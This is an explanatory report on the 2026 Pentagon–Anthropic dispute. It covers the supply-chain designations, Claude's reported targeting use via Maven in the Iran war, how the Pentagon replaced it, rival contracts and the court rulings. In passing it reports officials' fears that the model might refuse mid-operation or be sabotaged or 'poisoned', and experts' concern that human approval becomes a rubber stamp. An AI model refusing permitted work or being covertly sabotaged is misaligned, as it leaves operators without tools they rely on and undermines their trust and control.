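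Justice Department lawyers read Section 3252 narrowly in the California case. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, an analysis by a law firm that advises government contractors, the government's lawyers told the court that the designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a particular Pentagon project. They said a contractor with an ordinary license could even use Claude to write software for a national-security system. The Pentagon could still forbid that, but only under some other authority.

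Section 4713 was stricter because, under federal contracting rules, a designation applies to anything a contractor uses to perform a covered contract, whether or not the contractor delivers it to the government. The software company could therefore be in breach if its programmers used Claude on the Army job, even if the Army never received the model. TechNet and the other trade groups wrote that contractors now had to ask whether Claude was "touching, in any way, anything we do to perform this contract".

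The trade groups' members use Claude to write code, test products and find security flaws, and once its code is in a product they often can't tell which lines it wrote. In some cases they expected replacing it to take at least six months. The groups were arguing for Anthropic and had reason to stress the burden, but a rule about how people do their work is plainly harder to comply with than one about what they deliver. The rule about how people work also stayed in force, because the California court suspended only the Section 3252 designation in March.

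Neither designation covered the hospital's billing system. The Justice Department confirmed that Pentagon contractors could keep using Claude in their work for commercial customers and other federal agencies.

The designations did not bind civilian agencies either, because Hegseth had excluded Anthropic only from Pentagon purchasing. Those agencies stopped using Claude because Trump had told them to. The 2018 law that contains Section 4713 also allows broader exclusion and removal orders, which can require agencies to remove a product from systems where it is already installed. By early April the government had not issued such an order against Anthropic or sent agencies general instructions for carrying out Trump's post.

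Each agency therefore chose its own response. Leaders at the Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks to stop all staff from using Anthropic's tools. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, issued stop-work orders to Anthropic and told its teams to pause work that used the company's AI. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access temporarily while it waited for further guidance.

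The designations also affected companies that neither one covered. One of Anthropic's partners, which had been paying it millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

### Hegseth's wider ban and the companies' response

Hegseth's ban of 27 February on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic went much further than either law allowed. Read literally, it required the software company to stop using Claude for the hospital as well, or give up its Army contract.

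The government later conceded that no statute supported this ban and stopped defending it. At a hearing in the California case, a government lawyer said the ban was "no longer in case", according to notes published by Lawfare, a website on national-security law. But Hegseth never withdrew his post, and at an earlier hearing the government had refused to accept an injunction against the ban and said the Pentagon would "take action as needed".

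Contractors had reason to worry about the ban even though it had no legal basis, because the Pentagon has broad freedom to choose its suppliers. As the court observed, it could enforce the ban by quietly passing over companies that ignored it, and a company that lost a contract this way would have trouble proving why. Law firms suggested that military contractors reconsider their ties to Anthropic. In late April the trade groups were still asking whether a cloud company that offered Claude alongside other models counted as a military "partner", and whether it could keep offering Claude to customers with no connection to the government.

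In a forecast made for a lawsuit, Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government responded with news reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. By then, the California court had suspended most of the restrictions, so the growth is weak evidence of what the full set would have done.

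Lawyers for Microsoft, which sells access to Claude through its own products, concluded in early March that the designation allowed the company to keep offering Claude to customers other than the Pentagon and to keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense. In court later that month, Justice Department lawyers took much the same view of commercial work.

Lockheed Martin, the largest American defense contractor, was more cautious. It said it would follow the president's and the Pentagon's direction and look to other suppliers of language models. It expected little disruption because it did not depend on any single supplier. Lockheed earns most of its revenue from the US government, so replacing Claude was less risky than continuing to use it and waiting to see whether Hegseth meant what he had written.

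## Claude's use in the Iran war during the phaseout

The United States began a major air campaign against Iran on 28 February, within hours of the order to stop using Claude. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reported the same day that the military had used Claude in the attack. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, conducted the campaign as Operation Epic Fury. Its forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The conflict outlasted the six months that Trump had allowed for removing Claude. He was still looking for a way to end it on 30 August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

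### What the sources told reporters

"People familiar with the matter" told the Journal that commands around the world used Claude, and that Central Command used it to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. This account describes the command's general use of Claude and does not specify which of these tasks it performed for the first strikes. Olson (2026) raised that question four days later in a Bloomberg column titled *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*

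CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* cited two people familiar with the military's use of AI, who confirmed that the military had used Claude in the first weekend's attack and was still using it. CBS did not report what the military used it for.

The Washington Post published the most detailed account in the first week of March, and The News carried part of it in *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). According to The News, three unnamed people familiar with Maven told the Post that the platform was helping to find and prioritize targets in real time. Two of them said that Maven, paired with Claude, had come into daily use across most of the military over the previous year.

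Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran* summarizes the Post's more specific claims. Two sources said that as the military planned the strikes, Maven with Claude suggested hundreds of targets, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. One said the combination turned weeks of planning into almost real-time work, and that AI tools also assessed the damage after a strike.

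Two people also told the Post that the military would keep using Claude until it had a replacement. Tangermann's *After Banning Anthropic From Military Use, Pentagon Still Relying Heavily on It* attributes this claim to "military commanders", but The News describes the sources only as two of the people familiar with the system.

Reuters had also reported that the Pentagon used Claude to support operations against Iran. In a follow-up on 19 March, carried by Air Force Times (2026), its sources said the Pentagon was still using Claude. Reuters interviewed Pentagon staff, former officials and IT contractors for the article, some of them anonymously. A week later, Axios wrote that the military was using Claude "extensively" in the war. In April, Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* still described Claude as in use in the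 war.

These reports agree that the military used Claude in the war, although they may share some sources. The evidence about targeting is weaker because the details come mainly from two or three of the Post's sources. All of these accounts date from the first weeks of the war, so they are poor evidence of how much the military still relied on Claude by the summer, though some people said it was still running in Maven in late September.

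### What officials confirmed

Central Command declined to tell the Journal which systems it was using. Emil Michael told CBS that the Pentagon used Claude to synthesize documents and make logistics and supply chains more efficient, among other tasks, but he was describing the department's work in general.

Navy Admiral Liam Hulin told the Post that Central Command was "heavily using" Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads the command, said in a video on 11 March that AI tools were sifting large amounts of data and cutting some processes from hours or days to seconds. By then US forces had hit more than 5,500 targets. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* noted that Cooper did not name any AI system.

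The strongest official evidence came out in June, in an unrelated lawsuit over gas turbines at an xAI data center. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, stated under oath that Maven had enabled US forces to strike 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. According to the Express Tribune's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026), an AFP report, he also said that Grok, xAI's model, was already in use within Maven.

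The headline is probably an overstatement if it refers to those first strikes. xAI had only just agreed to work on classified systems when the war began, and Claude was then the language model in Maven. Stanley was also trying to protect xAI's power supply, which gave him a reason to stress Grok's importance. By June, however, the military could have used Maven without using Claude.

AFP adds that the government "had to acknowledge" in March that the military was still using Claude in the war, but does not say who acknowledged it. Hulin and Stanley confirmed Maven's part in the campaign, but neither they nor Cooper said what Claude did in it.

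### From summaries to targets

The uses described in these reports carry very different risks. If Claude summarizes a document badly, a reader can check the original. A mistake in a logistics plan may send supplies to the wrong place. Intelligence assessments and simulated battles can mislead commanders about the enemy or a plan's chances of success, but people still have to turn the results into orders. A suggested target is much closer to the use of a weapon, especially if it comes with coordinates and a priority ranking.

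It's hard to tell how much of the targeting Claude did. The Post's sources described Maven with Claude built into it, and Maven also uses computer vision to find possible targets in imagery. The coordinates probably came from imagery and other sensor data, with Claude helping to search, summarize or rank what the other software had found. The sources also credited the system with suggesting hundreds of targets, not all 1,000 struck on the first day.

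Cooper said humans would always make the final decisions on "what to shoot and what not to shoot and when to shoot". On 16 April he told a Pentagon briefing that humans were "always in the loop", according to The Morung Express's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. He did not say how long they spent on each target, how often they rejected a suggestion or whether they checked it against the underlying intelligence.

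Several experts doubted that such checks could keep up. Craig Jones, who studies war at Newcastle University, told the Guardian that AI was recommending targets faster, in some ways, than "the speed of thought" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, warned that making more decisions does not mean making the right ones. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, feared that human approval could become a "rubber stamp".

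The Next Web's *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (2026) cites the reported total of 13,000 targets by 6 April as support for this worry. A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds. That pace is a reason for concern, but it is a poor measure of how thoroughly targets were checked, because many people can review targets at the same time and planners had chosen at least some of them before the war started.

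The worst known case is the strike on an elementary school in Minab on 28 February. Amnesty International reported that it killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and several news organizations concluded that the weapon was probably an American-made Tomahawk missile. In March, Hegseth promised a thorough investigation, but by 10 June the Pentagon had not publicly accepted responsibility. Some people speculated that an error by Claude had caused the strike. No public evidence shows whether Claude had any part in choosing the target.

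Amodei said in June that he did not know either, because Anthropic could not see how the military used its models. He still thought the military had followed the principle that "a human makes the final decision". The Next Web pointed out that he could not know this without knowing how the military had used Claude. He may have been relying on statements like Cooper's. Even if a person did approve the strike, Claude could still have made an error, since people can approve bad recommendations.

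### Whether the two restrictions applied

No reported use of Claude in the war fell under the two restrictions. The reports concern a foreign enemy, not surveillance of Americans, and none describes a weapon that selected and attacked targets without a person. Suggesting and ranking targets for a person to approve did not break the ban on autonomous weapons. Before the war, Amodei had listed intelligence analysis, simulation and operational planning among the military uses Anthropic supported.

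Heidy Khlaaf, an AI researcher, thinks Anthropic drew this line in the wrong place. A guest on the radio program Science Friday relayed her argument that a model too unreliable for autonomous weapons is also too unreliable to advise the people who choose targets. Research on automation bias has found that people tend to believe what a machine tells them, so requiring their approval may not prevent the model's errors from being acted on.

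Anthropic's position depends on trained analysts catching enough of Claude's mistakes. That is plausible if they have time and access to the original intelligence, but much less so if they are working through a long list of targets during a bombing campaign. If officers approved targets without examining them, the military would have followed the restriction's wording but lost most of the protection it was meant to give.

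### The earlier operation in Venezuela

The Journal and the Post reported that the military had already used Claude in combat, in the January operation that captured Nicolás Maduro. The Post's sources called this the first use of an AI system in a major military operation. They said little about what Claude did there, beyond a vague reference to preventing terrorist plots.

A senior administration official told Axios in February that an Anthropic executive had asked someone at Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid, and had implied disapproval because "people were shot". Anthropic flatly denied this. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company had not discussed specific operations with the Pentagon or, outside routine technical conversations, with its partners.

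Ma reported that Michael said on a podcast on 6 March that he had feared a guardrail or a refusal by the model might leave troops at risk in "the next fight like this one". He also worried that a rogue developer might "poison the model". He said the fear of a refusal set off the leadership's alarm about depending on Anthropic.

### Relying on a supplier called a risk

The military was using Claude when the Iran war began, less than two months after the raid. This looks inconsistent with the Pentagon's claim that Anthropic might sabotage its own model. A commander who seriously expected sabotage would be unlikely to use the model to help plan strikes, even if the alternative was slower. One expert told Reuters that the continued use was "the clearest signal" of how highly the Pentagon valued Claude.

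The Post's sources also seemed more afraid of losing Claude than of using it. One said that the military would not let Amodei's decisions "cost a single American life". In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) promised to keep supplying Claude at a nominal price, with support from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the transition required and the government allowed. He said his top priority was that US forces should not lose their tools during "major combat operations".

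The counterargument is that a phaseout is meant for this situation, because switching Claude off on 28 February would have disrupted operations immediately to avoid a danger that might never arise. CBS cited a Defense One report that replacing Claude could take three months or longer. Michael said he needed "redundancy", which the Pentagon did not yet have. In April the D.C. Circuit also gave weight to the military's needs. According to *US court refuses to stay Pentagon’s ‘supply-chain risk’ blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the judges were reluctant to manage "how, and through whom," the Pentagon obtained vital AI.

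This reply explains the six months well, but it does not justify the designation. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, made that point in a March ruling when she wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). In August she also treated the Pentagon's continued pursuit of work with Anthropic as evidence against the claim that it feared the company (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

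The military's use of Claude in the war is therefore good evidence that the Pentagon did not urgently fear sabotage, though it could still have worried about dependence. The order in which people lost Claude supports the same conclusion. One official told Reuters that by 19 March some Pentagon staff had gone back to searching data by hand in Microsoft Excel, while the military was still using Claude in the war. If the Pentagon had mainly feared sabotage, it would have wanted to remove Claude from Maven first, but Maven was also one of the hardest places to replace it.

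## How the Pentagon replaced Claude, March to September 2026

Installing a replacement for Claude was quick. "It's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones," a source close to Palantir said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, about a week after Trump's order. It took longer for engineers to find the software that depended on Claude and rebuild what they had designed for it, and for security officials to approve the result for secret networks.

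### Steps in removing a built-in model

To replace Claude, engineers first inventory every program that sends text to it, including products from outside companies. Software companies build on each other's products, so an office may be using Claude without knowing it. The Pentagon took this step by ordering contractors, including the major defense firms, to assess and report how much they relied on Anthropic, according to Reuters' March interviews with Pentagon staff and contractors, carried in The Star's *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

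The next step is to choose a substitute that is allowed to run at the same classification level. In early March Maven had no such substitute, because Claude was the only language model publicly known to be running on the Pentagon's classified networks. The department first had to bring in other models, and its agreements with their developers are well documented.

Next, engineers redirect the program's requests from Claude to the new model, which may require changing both the address they are sent to and their format. Public accounts of the Maven work don't describe this step, but it is general practice in any such replacement.

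Prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) usually take more effort to adapt, since instructions that suit one model may work badly with another. Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters that developers had built some of its prompts and workflows with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of them said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Elsewhere in the Pentagon, developers expected to lose agents they had made to search large amounts of data. In *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, the law firm Taft told contractors to expect similar work on their own tools.

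Engineers normally run the same tasks through both models and compare the answers before anyone relies on the new version. The Pentagon tested rival models that spring, but on a platform separate from Maven, so those tests could show which models people preferred but not whether a rebuilt Maven worked properly.

Finally, security officials have to approve the changed system for use with classified data. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, called software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and said even installing Microsoft Office takes many months.

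If Saunders' estimate had applied to Maven, the Pentagon could not have replaced Claude there before the spring of 2027. It moved much faster, according to the official account. Officials may have hurried the reviews, or they may have treated a new model as a change to an already approved system. The Pentagon declined to discuss the specifics with Scientific American.

The users also have to adjust. People who have worked with Claude for months know which prompts it handles badly and which answers need double-checking. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. She expected the most disruption for the heaviest users, who had built the most customized workflows.

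The way the Pentagon used Claude made it easier to replace. Kahn said the Pentagon used it more like a chatbot than an agent, on top of existing software and with no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. In CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, a source who knew Claude's military uses said its main task was sifting through intelligence reports, summarizing them and finding patterns. Several companies' models can do that kind of work, though not necessarily equally well.

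### The removal orders of March and April

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, signed the memorandum ordering the removal. CBS News and Reuters, which both saw it, date it to 6 March. Senior leaders received it on 9 March, the day Anthropic sued. The memorandum gave them 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, so the deadline was 2 September, six days after the six months Hegseth had announced would end.

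Davies told officials to start with systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defense, according to *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026). But some office staff lost Claude first.

The order also covered contractors' work for the Pentagon. Contracting officers had 30 days to notify the contractors, who had to certify full compliance by the end of the 180 days. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Reuters that most vendors would find it very hard to certify this for their whole supply chain. Their software might, for example, contain open-source code that came from Anthropic.

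Davies alone could grant exceptions, and only "in rare and extraordinary circumstances". An office requesting one had to show that it needed Anthropic's product for mission-critical national security work and had "no viable alternative", and had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. Turner expected "a flurry of waiver requests".

The best-known exception was the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Pentagon that intercepts foreign communications. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that the agency was still allowed to use Anthropic's products. Its officials argued that without Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, it would be far harder to find and fix weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems. The government was also testing whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks. It is unclear whether the NSA had one of Davies' exemptions or some other permission.

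On 2 April Davies issued a second memorandum, which Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) made public in July. The new memorandum restarted the 180 days, which moved the deadline to 29 September. It also stopped calling Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk", but otherwise matched the first almost word for word. The California court had suspended the Section 3252 designation in late March, so Davies probably dropped the phrase to keep the removal going without relying on that designation.

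Not all contractors passed on the new wording. In April, the drone maker General Atomics sent its suppliers *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026), which described Anthropic's products as an unacceptable supply-chain risk, as the first memorandum had. The notice said the restriction applied to all defense contracts and asked suppliers to answer any inquiry quickly.

### The first weeks

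Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, gave the first public estimate of how long the work would take. He said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use in the Iran war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (17 March 2026). He also said engineers had begun work on several other language models, which the Pentagon expected to have ready for operations "very soon", according to eWeek's *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute*. Both statements can be true, because a model can be ready on a network well before engineers have connected a program like Maven to it.

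One contractor told Reuters that the department's career IT staff hated the order to replace Claude because military users had finally become comfortable with AI. The contractor considered Claude the best model and said that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. An official called the change wasteful but said that staff were complying because nobody wanted to end a career over it.

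A Pentagon technologist said some staff were deliberately slow to replace Claude because they were still using it to build workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. Others wondered whether to commit to a competitor or to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly.

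Most of these people were anonymous, and those who had built the most around Claude stood to lose the most work, so their preference is only partly evidence that Claude was better. One senior official sympathized with the developers who had lost Claude Code but said that they should not rely on a single tool.

The Pentagon also began talking to much smaller suppliers. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that Smack Technologies, a startup with 19 employees, described a surge of interest from the military. Second Front, which helps technology firms meet the requirements for secure Pentagon networks, also reported much more demand from companies that already had AI products to sell.

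### The agreements with xAI, OpenAI and Google

The Pentagon had started looking for replacements before the split. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, signed first. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported the agreement on 23 February, the day before Hegseth's ultimatum. xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard, and the report mentions no separate limit on surveillance or autonomous weapons. It was unclear then whether Grok could fully replace Claude, or how long that would take.

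The same report described OpenAI as "not close to getting a deal", although the Pentagon had revived the talks "with a new sense of urgency". OpenAI and the Pentagon reached a deal four days later. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) announced it on 28 February and published some of the contract's wording, so this deal is the best documented of the three.

OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models "for all lawful purposes". Under the contract, the models will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The first version of the contract prohibited only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, and tied that ban to existing legal authorities.

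The Intercept (2026) reported widespread criticism of how vague this was. On 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added that the Pentagon shall not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The new text expressly covers personal data the government buys from companies. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use its services without a new agreement.

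The addition addresses much of Amodei's objection about purchased data. Within a week of his refusal, the Pentagon agreed in writing not to deliberately use OpenAI's models for surveillance based on such data. But the clause covers only intentional surveillance, so it does not address his other concern, that a model might collect more about Americans than its user intended. The clause also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which leaves room to argue about whether it forbids anything the law allows.

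OpenAI's weapons clause is further from what Anthropic wanted. It bars autonomous use only where another rule requires human control, while Anthropic wanted a ban that did not depend on other rules. OpenAI says the contract refers to today's laws and policies, so later changes would not loosen it. However, the published clause on human control cites "Department policy" without a date.

OpenAI relies more on technical limits. It supplies its models only through the cloud, not on devices in the field, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. Cloud-only access makes it harder to use the models in such weapons, but a weapon with a working data link could in principle take instructions from a distant data center. The company also says it keeps control of its safety systems, including software that checks how people use the model, and that its engineers and researchers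 with security clearances will be involved.

If the arrangement works as OpenAI describes it, the company has more influence over a model in military use than Anthropic ever had. OpenAI publicly claims the right to run and update safety software around its models. Michael had treated the possibility of such influence as a danger in Anthropic's case, but the Pentagon accepted it from a supplier it trusted more, which suggests that trust and contract terms mattered more to the Pentagon than technical access.

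Google amended its existing Pentagon contract two months later, on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware. The next day, it confirmed that the military could use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". More than 580 Google employees had just signed a letter asking the company to refuse classified work. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* quotes a clause under which the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control".

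That wording is weaker than OpenAI's. The Next Web reads it as advice rather than a prohibition, and the quoted text does not define appropriate oversight. The government can also ask Google to adjust its safety settings and content filters. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, citing a report by The Information, says the contract gives Google no veto over how the government uses its models. The full terms are classified, so they may contain limits that are not public.

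On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to provide AI for "lawful operational use" at Impact Levels 6 and 7. The War Department release lists SpaceX (which had merged with xAI earlier in the year), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection (a startup backed by Nvidia). Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) explains that Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems.

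Not all eight companies in the announcement were ready to replace Claude. Several mainly supply chips or cloud computing, and a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still finalizing their contracts. The department did not say when the models would be available or what it was paying.

### Tests by 25 experienced users

The Pentagon began comparing models at the start of March, three days after Hegseth announced the designation on X, but the tests did not become public until late May. A senior defense official described them to Bloomberg, whose report The Star published as *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026). Twenty-five "power users" from five regional commands, all already heavy users of the department's AI tools, tested models from OpenAI, Google and others to find out which best supported military operations.

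According to the official, the models gave different answers to the same prompts, and the testers got better results when they adapted the prompts to each model. This is direct evidence that replacing Claude meant rewriting prompts. A comparison using prompts written for Claude would therefore have favored Claude, so people who had just switched may have judged its competitors too harshly at first.

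Some testers had expected to prefer Claude, the official said, but the Pentagon met less resistance to other models than it had feared. The official would not share scores or interim rankings, but said the Pentagon might publish the final evaluation. Without the results, readers can conclude little about the models' quality from the tests. The preferences of 25 people can show whether experienced users find a model acceptable, but not how often it makes a serious mistake in an intelligence summary.

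### The Air Force's deadline for contractors

The second memorandum gave the whole department until 29 September, but the order moved slowly down the hierarchy. The Air Force took seven weeks to issue its own version, which is less than a page long, on 21 May. On 9 July, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which develops technology for the service, told its contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove the products by 1 September.

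AFRL set its date four weeks early to allow for paperwork and contract changes. A contractor that first heard from AFRL on 9 July had 23 days for the inventory and 54 days in all, less than a third of the 180 days Davies had given the department. Some contractors had received earlier notice. The trade groups supporting Anthropic in court had said replacing Claude could take some companies at least six months.

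Contractors reported through an online form, and AFRL depended on each company to find its own uses of Claude and report them honestly. The order covered products and services from Anthropic and any of its "affiliated offices or entities". Breaking Defense pointed out that compiling an accurate inventory could be complex, since one supplier's software often contains another's.

### ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil

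On 31 August the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work, which had offered only Google's Gemini since December 2025. Both are government versions approved at Impact Level 5. The Pentagon had planned to offer Claude there too until the contract dispute, according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). Claude never ran on GenAI.mil, but the new models gave staff who had lost it elsewhere more alternatives.

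ChatGPT Mil is for document-heavy work, such as planning, policy, logistics and administration. Staff can upload files, keep long projects together and build custom versions of the chatbot for repeated tasks like filling out travel forms. Grok for Government offers faster and slower reasoning modes and reusable "playbooks". In *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, an official Pentagon News article, Lopez suggested that users could now get "a first, second and third opinion".

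The launch shows how slowly the Pentagon could add even a willing supplier for unclassified work. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) had announced ChatGPT's arrival nearly seven months earlier, on 9 February. Staff initially got GPT-5.4 Terra, with the newer GPT-5.6 Terra promised soon. Hegseth's January memorandum had called for new models to reach the troops within 30 days of their public release.

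DefenseScoop found the December 2025 launch of GenAI.mil hasty, according to Fortune (2026). Even so, more than 1.3 million people had used the platform by 1 May, according to the Pentagon. That is a large number for five months, but it includes anyone who tried the platform, so it doesn't show how many used it regularly or found it useful.

### Michael's estimate and the users' opinions

On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the move away from Anthropic on classified systems was complete. He said Maven had moved months earlier and the Pentagon would finish by the end of the month. People familiar with Maven later disputed his claim about that system. Vincent reported Michael's remarks from a defense industry conference.

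Michael did not say whether the 90% was a share of systems, contracts, users or prompts. If he was counting systems, the last 10% could have included the most heavily used ones. The figure is useful mainly as an official admission that the work was unfinished after both the original six months and the first memorandum's deadline had passed.

He was enthusiastic about the replacements. Military users of Maven who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT "liked it a lot better than Anthropic", he said, and found Grok "way faster than both of them". He presented these as strengths suited to different missions. Speed helps analysts who have many reports to get through, but a faster model is not necessarily more accurate. He did not say which version of Claude the users had in mind. If they were comparing a new ChatGPT with a Claude model from the previous year, some of the improvement would have come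 from a year of progress across the industry.

Two officials at the same conference, who spoke anonymously about GenAI.mil, were more reserved about the government's tools. One used them wherever possible and required staff to run their work through AI at least once, but said the technology was "not perfect". The other paid for Claude at home and could do work there in 20 minutes that took four hours on government systems.

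The second official's comparison reflects the platform more than the models. The official complained that GenAI.mil could not connect to other programs, did not work inside an email inbox, and did not allow agents. Claude would presumably have been less useful too under the same limits. The complaint about agents is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's announcement in May that users had deployed hundreds of thousands of them on the platform, unless the official meant more capable agents than the ones it offered.

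No published measurement supports either view. Michael was defending a policy he had helped to make, and the two officials were describing their own experience on unclassified systems. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, who also had an interest in the outcome, said in October that the change had caused no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). A useful comparison would give each model the same military tasks, with prompts adapted to that model, and measure both errors and time saved.

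Michael's best argument for the change was that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any developer can fall behind. That argument did not depend on how the models compared that month. He asked, in effect, what would have happened if the one model had been Gemini or another that hadn't kept up, leaving troops with an inferior tool. He had made the same argument since the spring. In March he said of the AI companies, "I just I want all of them," according to Fortune (2026), and on 1 May he called it "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner".

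Relying on a single supplier is risky, as the difficulty of removing Claude suggests. That is a reason to add suppliers, but the Pentagon also excluded one of the strongest. In May, Bloomberg reported that experts considered Mythos far ahead of its competitors, while Michael expected rivals to release models with similar abilities every month or two. Excluding Anthropic would do the military little harm if he was right, but otherwise it would leave troops using models that had fallen behind, which he had warned about.

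Contracts for several models also do not by themselves make switching easy. As the spring tests showed, each model may need its own prompts, and engineers have to test each one in every program that uses it. The Pentagon will depend less on a single company only if it keeps doing this work for more than one model at a time.

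## The court rulings and why none stopped the removal, March to September 2026

While engineers were replacing Claude, Anthropic won two rulings in California and lost two in Washington. The California rulings did not keep Claude in the Pentagon's systems because neither side disputed that the Pentagon could choose its own AI supplier, and the judge had no authority over the Section 4713 designation.

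### Why there were two cases

Anthropic filed both lawsuits on 9 March. Only the D.C. Circuit could review the Section 4713 designation, as Judge Gregory Katsas explained in the court's September opinion. Such cases go directly to a panel of three appeals judges, without first going through a trial court. Anthropic challenged the Section 3252 designation in a trial court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, before Judge Rita Lin.

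The California case was also much broader. It covered Trump's order to all agencies, Hegseth's ban on commercial activity, and the Section 3252 designation, and the defendants included more than a dozen civilian agencies. The D.C. Circuit had to decide only whether the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic from its own supply chain under Section 4713. A judge who looks at all the measures together is more likely to see a punishment than one who looks at the exclusion alone, which probably explains part of the courts' later disagreement.

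### The injunction of 26 March

Lin granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that restrains the defendant until the court decides the case, 17 days after Anthropic sued. It suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the Section 3252 designation.

In her ruling, Lin described Trump's order as a permanent debarment (a formal exclusion from government contracts) "with absolutely no pre- or post-deprivation process". A company facing debarment normally gets notice and a chance to answer. Chambers' *The Department’s War with Anthropic*, a law firm's analysis, adds that Lin suspected the Pentagon of assembling its whole record after Hegseth announced the outcome.

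The injunction restored the situation as it stood on 27 February before the two social media posts, so the government could still take any lawful step that had been open to it then. Lin wrote that her order did "not require the Department of War to use Anthropic's products or services". The order also did not stop the Pentagon from moving to other AI companies, as long as it followed the ordinary rules.

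The government appealed on 2 April to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above Lin's, but did not ask for an emergency order lifting the injunction. Both sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. The government could wait because the injunction did little to delay the removal. On the day of the appeal, the Pentagon's chief information officer reissued the removal order without calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

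### The refusal of a stay on 8 April

On 11 March Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a stay, which would have suspended the Section 4713 designation while the court reviewed it. Katsas and Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson and Neomi Rao denied the request in an unsigned statement. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* contrasts the four-page statement with Lin's 43-page March ruling.

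A court deciding whether to grant a stay considers whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm, whether a stay would harm the other side, and what the public interest requires. In their April statement, the judges found that the harm to the government outweighed the harm to the challenger, but they did not discuss who was likely to win.

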